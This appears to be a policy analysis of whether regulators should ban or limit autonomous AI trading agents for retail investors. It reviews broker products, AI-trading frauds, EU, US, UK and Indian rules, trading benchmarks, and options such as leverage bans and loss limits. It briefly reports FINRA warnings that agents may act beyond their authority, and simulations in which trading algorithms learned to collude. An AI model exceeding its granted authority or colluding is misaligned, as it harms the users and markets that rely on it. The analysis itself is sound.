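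The websites depend on larger companies. Indicator found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of the 85 sites, and that 54 let users sign in through Google. These companies have offices and assets in Europe, so regulators may achieve more by getting them to withdraw their services than by pursuing each anonymous seller.

The EU ban is too new for anyone to have measured its effects. Researchers could compare visits to nudification apps from the EU with visits from elsewhere, although users who hid their location would make the ban look more effective than it was. Repeated surveys asking teenagers in several countries whether anyone had made a fake nude of them would be slower but would measure the harm itself.

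## Autonomous trading agents: would a ban be justified?

An AI trading agent can lose its user's money, so the harm should be about as easy to measure as the harm from binary options. Yet no authority in the United States, Britain or the EU seems to have banned these agents for ordinary investors, or formally proposed to, in 2025 or 2026. A regulator that wanted a ban would have to use powers that legislators wrote with other products in mind.

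In June 2026, seven Democrats in the US House of Representatives, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to ask whether it required limits on funding or order size, and what liability AI developers had. They did not propose a ban. They asked for answers by 31 July, but elmerdata.ai had found no public reply by 13 August (*Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, 2026).

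The SEC's chairman seems unlikely to want a ban. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, Atkins (2026) listed "outright prohibitions" among the SEC's tools, but held up the flexibility the agency gave electronic trading systems in the 1990s as an example to follow.

### What consumers can buy

Rule-based bots are the oldest type of trading agent. The user or seller writes a rule, such as "buy when the price falls 5% in a day", and the software follows it mechanically. The user can predict what the bot will do, though not whether it will make money.

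Newer tools connect an AI model to a brokerage account. The user might write "sell some shares if technology companies exceed 40% of my portfolio", and the model works out which orders to place. *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents* (Chmiel, 2026) reports that at least ten brokers and trading platforms introduced such connections between January and June 2026. These connections give the model very different amounts of freedom.

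| Service | What the AI model can do |
|---|---|
| Interactive Brokers | Draft orders for the customer to approve |
| Scalable Capital | Prepare trades and savings plans for the customer to approve |
| eToro | Manage a separate account, starting at $200 |
| Robinhood | Buy and sell on its own in a separate account |
| Coinbase for Agents | Trade and make payments within limits that the user sets |

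The first two are not strictly trading agents, because the customer approves each trade. Robinhood's agents could trade only shares at launch, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. The Information reported that Robinhood customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July. That is equal to about 0.25% of Robinhood's 27.7 million customers, and most of those who opened accounts were experimenting.

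Crypto agents that can make payments carry an extra risk because cryptocurrency transfers normally can't be reversed. Coinbase launched its service in June 2026, according to The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026). Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) describes a different trading bot that sent someone $250,000 instead of a small tip. None of the ten launches that Chmiel describes lets an agent withdraw or move money, so companies can evidently offer trading without that risk.

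### Frauds sold as AI trading

Some sellers of "AI trading" have no working agent. In January 2024 the U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission warned investors about them in *AI Won't Turn Trading Bots into Money Machines*. One of its examples was Mirror Trading International, a South African company that claimed to have a profitable currency-trading bot. The company took in at least 29,421 bitcoin, worth more than $1.7 billion, and its operators misappropriated the money.

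Real investment firms also exaggerate their use of AI. In March 2024 two advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay the SEC a combined $400,000 over false claims about it. Both were genuine advisers, but they did not provide customers with the technology they advertised.

As with binary options, these deceptions were already illegal, so they are a weak reason to ban agents that work. A request to send money to the seller is a useful warning sign, because a customer who connects an agent to a licensed broker leaves the money with the broker. Mirror Trading International's customers had to send their bitcoin to the company.

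### Which powers could reach an agent

Under the EU's product intervention power in MiFIR, ESMA can restrict "a type of financial activity or practice" as well as a financial instrument. An AI agent is not a financial instrument, because it is not a share, a derivative or any other investment. But ESMA could restrict a practice, such as a broker accepting orders from an AI system when the retail client has not approved each one. National regulators have the same power, and ESMA's online rulebook contains a similar one for crypto-assets.

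A ban under the EU's product intervention power would bind brokers but probably not the developer of the AI model. ESMA warned in 2017 that the power did not cover fund management companies, and a company like OpenAI or Anthropic looks even less like an investment firm. This gap matters little as long as the agent needs a broker to place its orders.

ESMA would also have to show that existing rules do not solve the problem, which would be harder than it was for binary options. Unlike a binary options firm, a broker whose own agent trades for its clients would need a portfolio management licence and would have to check that the service suited each client.

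ESMA's guidance on copy trading, in which a client's account automatically repeats another person's trades, is the closest precedent. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Copy Trading* (2023) treats copy trading as portfolio management when trades execute automatically, but not when the client must act before each one. According to earlier ESMA guidance reported by LeapRate, automatic execution still counts as portfolio management if the client sets a maximum investment or loss. ESMA's *Autotrading* (2025) applies the same test to crypto-assets. The table extends this reasoning to AI.

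| Arrangement | Probable treatment in the EU |
|---|---|
| The broker's own agent trades automatically | Portfolio management |
| The broker's AI recommends trades that the client approves | Investment advice |
| The client connects an outside AI model, which trades automatically | Unclear |
| The client asks a chatbot for ideas, then places the orders | Execution only, for the broker |

Many brokers now offer the third arrangement. A broker can argue, as American brokers already do, that the agent belongs to the client and the broker only executes orders. Foster and Sherman cite disclosures in which platforms say that they do not control, supervise or audit the agents. An EU regulator could reply that the broker built the connection and advertises it. ESMA considers it "highly unlikely" that a copy trading firm with a direct link to the copied trader provides only execution, and a broker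 that selects which AI models to support has a similar link.

Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* explains that the rules on algorithmic trading apply when a computer decides details of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with little or no human intervention. In February 2026 ESMA interpreted this definition broadly, so a trade can count as algorithmic even if a person intervenes before the order goes out. An investment firm that uses somebody else's algorithm remains fully responsible for it, according to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. CMS finds it unclear how this would work when one company's algorithm generates the orders and another company executes them.

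These rules protect markets more than customers. Firms must block orders that are too large or too far from the market price, and must limit how often an algorithm can repeat an order. An agent that makes 1,000 small, pointless trades at normal prices could pass every check.

In Britain, the FCA's authority depends on whether a company carries on a regulated activity. In *The Mills Review*, a report for the FCA, Mills (2026) warned that general-purpose AI could shape people's financial decisions without clearly carrying on a regulated activity. About 26% of British adults trust such tools for financial advice, though few know they would have no formal route to compensation. The FCA plans to review the limits of its authority by January 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*.

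### Software that the customer runs alone

Suppose Marta, an investor in Vienna, downloads an open-weight model, runs it on her laptop and gives it access to her brokerage account. She is managing her own money, so she needs no licence. After the download, she receives no service from the developer or anyone else except her broker.

A ban could require Marta's broker to reject automated orders. That would work if her agent used the broker's official connection for software, which identifies orders as automated. But some AI models can operate a website by clicking buttons as a person would, and the broker would then have to infer from the timing of the clicks that Marta was not at the keyboard. If the agent traded cryptocurrency on a decentralised exchange, where a program matches the orders, there might be no broker to regulate.

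India regulates the connection itself. In February 2025 its securities regulator, SEBI, issued a framework that requires brokers to tag retail customers' algorithmic orders so that exchanges can trace them. Investors who write their own software must register it only if it sends orders above a set rate. A company that sells algorithms without revealing their logic must register as a research analyst, and this requirement would probably apply to a company that sells an AI agent. These rules would reach Marta's agent through the official connection but would still miss an agent that clicked buttons on the website.

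### How well the agents trade

No broker seems to have published the profits and losses of its agent accounts. The available evidence comes from experiments, mostly with models from 2025.

*StockBench* (2025) tested AI agents on four months of share prices that the models could not have seen in training. Most agents earned more than the 0.4% return from buying and holding shares, and several returned more than 2%. Every agent also had a smaller maximum fall in value than the 15.2% fall from buying and holding.

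Four months is too short to separate skill from luck. If an agent's yearly return typically differs from the market's by 10 percentage points, its four-month return will typically differ by about 6, so a lead of 2 points means little. The smaller falls may not require skill either. An investor who kept a fifth of their money in cash and the rest in the same shares would have been down about 12% at the worst point, about as much as the best agents.

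Live trials of trading agents had mixed results. *When Agents Trade* (2025) reported that agents often beat buying and holding, but one trading program lost 38.72% on Tesla shares with one AI model and gained 21.91% with another. In *LiveTradeBench* (2025), a 50-day trial, agents that did well in one market did not reliably do well in another. Models that scored highly on general tests were not necessarily better traders, so a customer cannot find a good agent just by choosing the most capable chatbot.

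*PredictionMarketBench* (2026) shows how an agent can lose money by trading too much. It replayed the prices of event contracts on bitcoin, the weather and American football.

| Trader | Contracts traded | Total result | Result per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that traded at random | 83 | −$5.13 | −6.2 cents |
| Agent using a small AI model | 2,077 | −$110.62 | −5.3 cents |
| Simple rule based on recent prices | 714 | +$66.68 | +9.3 cents |

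The AI agent lost slightly less per contract than the random program, but more than 20 times as much overall because it traded 25 times as many contracts. The test used one small model and four sets of prices, so it is weak evidence about the best current models. The simple rule's profit came almost entirely from bitcoin and could have been luck.

Newer models may predict prices well and still take too much risk. *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers* (Hong, 2026) describes a June 2026 test by the investment firm Elm Wealth. Its researchers gave four AI models old front pages of the *Wall Street Journal* and asked them to bet on how markets had moved. Claude beat human players in 76% of about 200 sessions and ChatGPT in 63%, though the models may have remembered some of the events from training.

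The models' bets on shares averaged between 7 and 12 times the money they had. The American stock market has moved by more than 9% on seven days since 2000. A trader who bet 12 times their money on shares rising would lose 108% of it in a 9% fall. The models could explain standard formulas for sizing bets but did not apply them well. EU limits on contracts for difference (CFDs) would not prevent such bets, because the limits allow positions of up to 20 times the deposit on major share indices.

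More capable models will not necessarily make most users richer. If millions of investors use equally good agents, they cannot all beat the market, because one trader outperforms it only if another underperforms. Trading costs then make the average active trader do worse than someone who holds the whole market.

A regulator should compare how users trade with an agent to how they would trade without it, which may be worse. In *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (2000), Brad Barber and Terrance Odean studied 66,465 American households. Those that traded most earned 11.4% a year while the market returned 17.9%. An agent that stopped such a household from trading so often would help it, but one that made constant trading effortless could reduce the household's returns.

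American regulators have warned about autonomous trading agents but have not published a loss rate for them. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, warned that an agent with a badly designed goal could make decisions that hurt investors or markets. It has also warned that agents may act beyond their authority, according to The News International. Both risks are plausible, but the warnings do not show how often either occurs.

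### The same loss from two products

Someone who buys 100 binary options for €100 each, with an expected loss of 10%, loses €1,000 on average. An agent with no skill can lose just as much. Suppose it makes 1,000 trades of €1,000, and each costs 0.1% in fees and the gap between buying and selling prices. Its gains and losses before costs roughly cancel out, but the costs add up:

1,000 × €1,000 × 0.1% = €1,000

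If the result of each trade typically varies by 2%, or €20, luck typically shifts the total result of 1,000 trades by about €632. The unskilled agent then has about a 94% chance of leaving its user with an overall loss, compared with 86% for 100 of the binary options in ESMA's calculation.

But a regulator can greatly reduce the agent's loss without banning it.

| Agent's trading | Number of trades | Size of each trade | Cost | Average loss |
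|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 1,000 | €1,000 | 0.1% | €1,000 |
| Lower cost | 1,000 | €1,000 | 0.02% | €200 |
| Fewer trades | 100 | €1,000 | 0.1% | €100 |
| Borrowing to trade ten times as much | 1,000 | €10,000 | 0.1% | €10,000 |

The last row shows why borrowing matters even if an agent never makes a disastrous bet. Each €10,000 trade costs €10, so a customer who deposited €1,000 would, on average, run out of money after about 100 trades.

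Buying fewer binary options would reduce the buyer's total loss, but the buyer would still lose an average of 10% on each contract because the seller makes its money from that loss. A broker can instead make money by charging low fees, without its customers having to lose. An agent can buy a share index fund, pay the cost once and hold it for years. But a broker that earns money on every trade still has a reason to prefer agents that trade often.

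### Herding and learned collusion

Agents could also harm people who do not use them. Foster and Sherman worry that agents trained on similar data will react to news the same way, which could turn a small fall in prices into a large one. The market for agents is already concentrated, since nine of the ten launches in Chmiel's article named Claude as a model customers could use.

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), the Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee repeated a classic herding experiment with AI models in place of people. The models relied more on their own information and less on what others had done than human traders had. They could still be led to herd when the researchers explicitly guided them towards profitable decisions. The experiment also did not rule out the simpler problem of thousands of copies of one model reaching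 the same conclusion independently.

Algorithms can also learn to collude. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which several algorithms had private information and learned by trial and error. The algorithms learned, without communicating, to trade less aggressively than competitors normally would, which kept their joint profits high.

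This happened in two ways. In some markets, the algorithms learned to punish one another with aggressive trading when prices suggested that one had stopped cooperating. In others, an algorithm had a few unlucky losses from aggressive trading and wrongly learned to avoid it. The second route requires no strategy, so it could be hard to detect. But these were simple learning programs in a simulation, not language models in real brokerage accounts.

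Many securities offences require proof of intent, so they may be hard to apply if no person is behind an agent's act. Hall, in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, asks what could replace that proof. Regulators will need an answer whether or not they ban retail agents, because large funds are much more able to move prices than Robinhood's 70,000 agent accounts.

### Bans and limits compared

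**A ban for everyone** is best supported by these market risks, because only a ban that included professionals would cover the traders large enough to cause a crash. Firms also wouldn't have to check a client's status. But professional trading without algorithms is now the exception, according to ESMA's 2026 briefing. A ban would have to distinguish clearly between forbidden AI agents and the ordinary software that helps banks place orders, and nobody has defined that difference. Emergency shutdowns and limits on order size address the risk of a crash more directly.

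A retail ban would be easier to impose now than later. Few people depend on agents yet, and brokers could enforce most of it by requiring the customer to approve each order, as Scalable Capital already does. Approval would also slow trading, since a customer who spent 30 seconds on each of 1,000 orders would need more than eight hours. Mills makes a good argument that consenting once may not be enough when an agent keeps making decisions, because losses can build up before the customer notices.

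A retail ban on trading agents would stop even an agent that puts €100 a month into an index fund, which is probably better than what many investors do themselves. ESMA could show that the average binary options buyer would lose money under any milder rule, but no regulator can show this for agents, so a retail ban would probably fail the EU's test for bans at present.

There is a stronger case for banning agents that trade with borrowed money. In the Elm Wealth test, current models took excessive positions, and the American leverage cap reduced losses among the human traders who had borrowed most. Brokers could enforce the ban by switching off borrowing in agent accounts, and users would keep most of the plausible benefits. The ban would also have to cover products with borrowing built in, such as options, CFDs and crypto perpetual futures, which track a price without an expiry date. EU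 limits on CFDs probably cover many perpetual futures already, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA reminds firms of their obligations under CFD product intervention measures* (2026), but they restrict leverage rather than ban it.

Loss limits with published results would leave customers the most choice and produce the missing evidence. A broker could stop an agent after it lost, say, 10% of the account, and let the customer restart it only after reviewing its trades. Customers could get round the limit by opening accounts with several brokers, and a sudden fall in prices could cause a larger loss before the agent stopped. The limit would still catch slow losses from overtrading that a busy customer might miss.

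Each broker could also publish the median return of its agent accounts after costs, the share that did worse than an index fund, and the costs as a percentage of deposits. The figures would have to include closed accounts, or they would omit the worst results. Brokers already hold these records, so a regulator could have a year of data by early 2028 if it required brokers to report it from January 2027. If most accounts did much worse than the index fund even with borrowing switched off and trading costs capped, the case for a retail ban would be far stronger.
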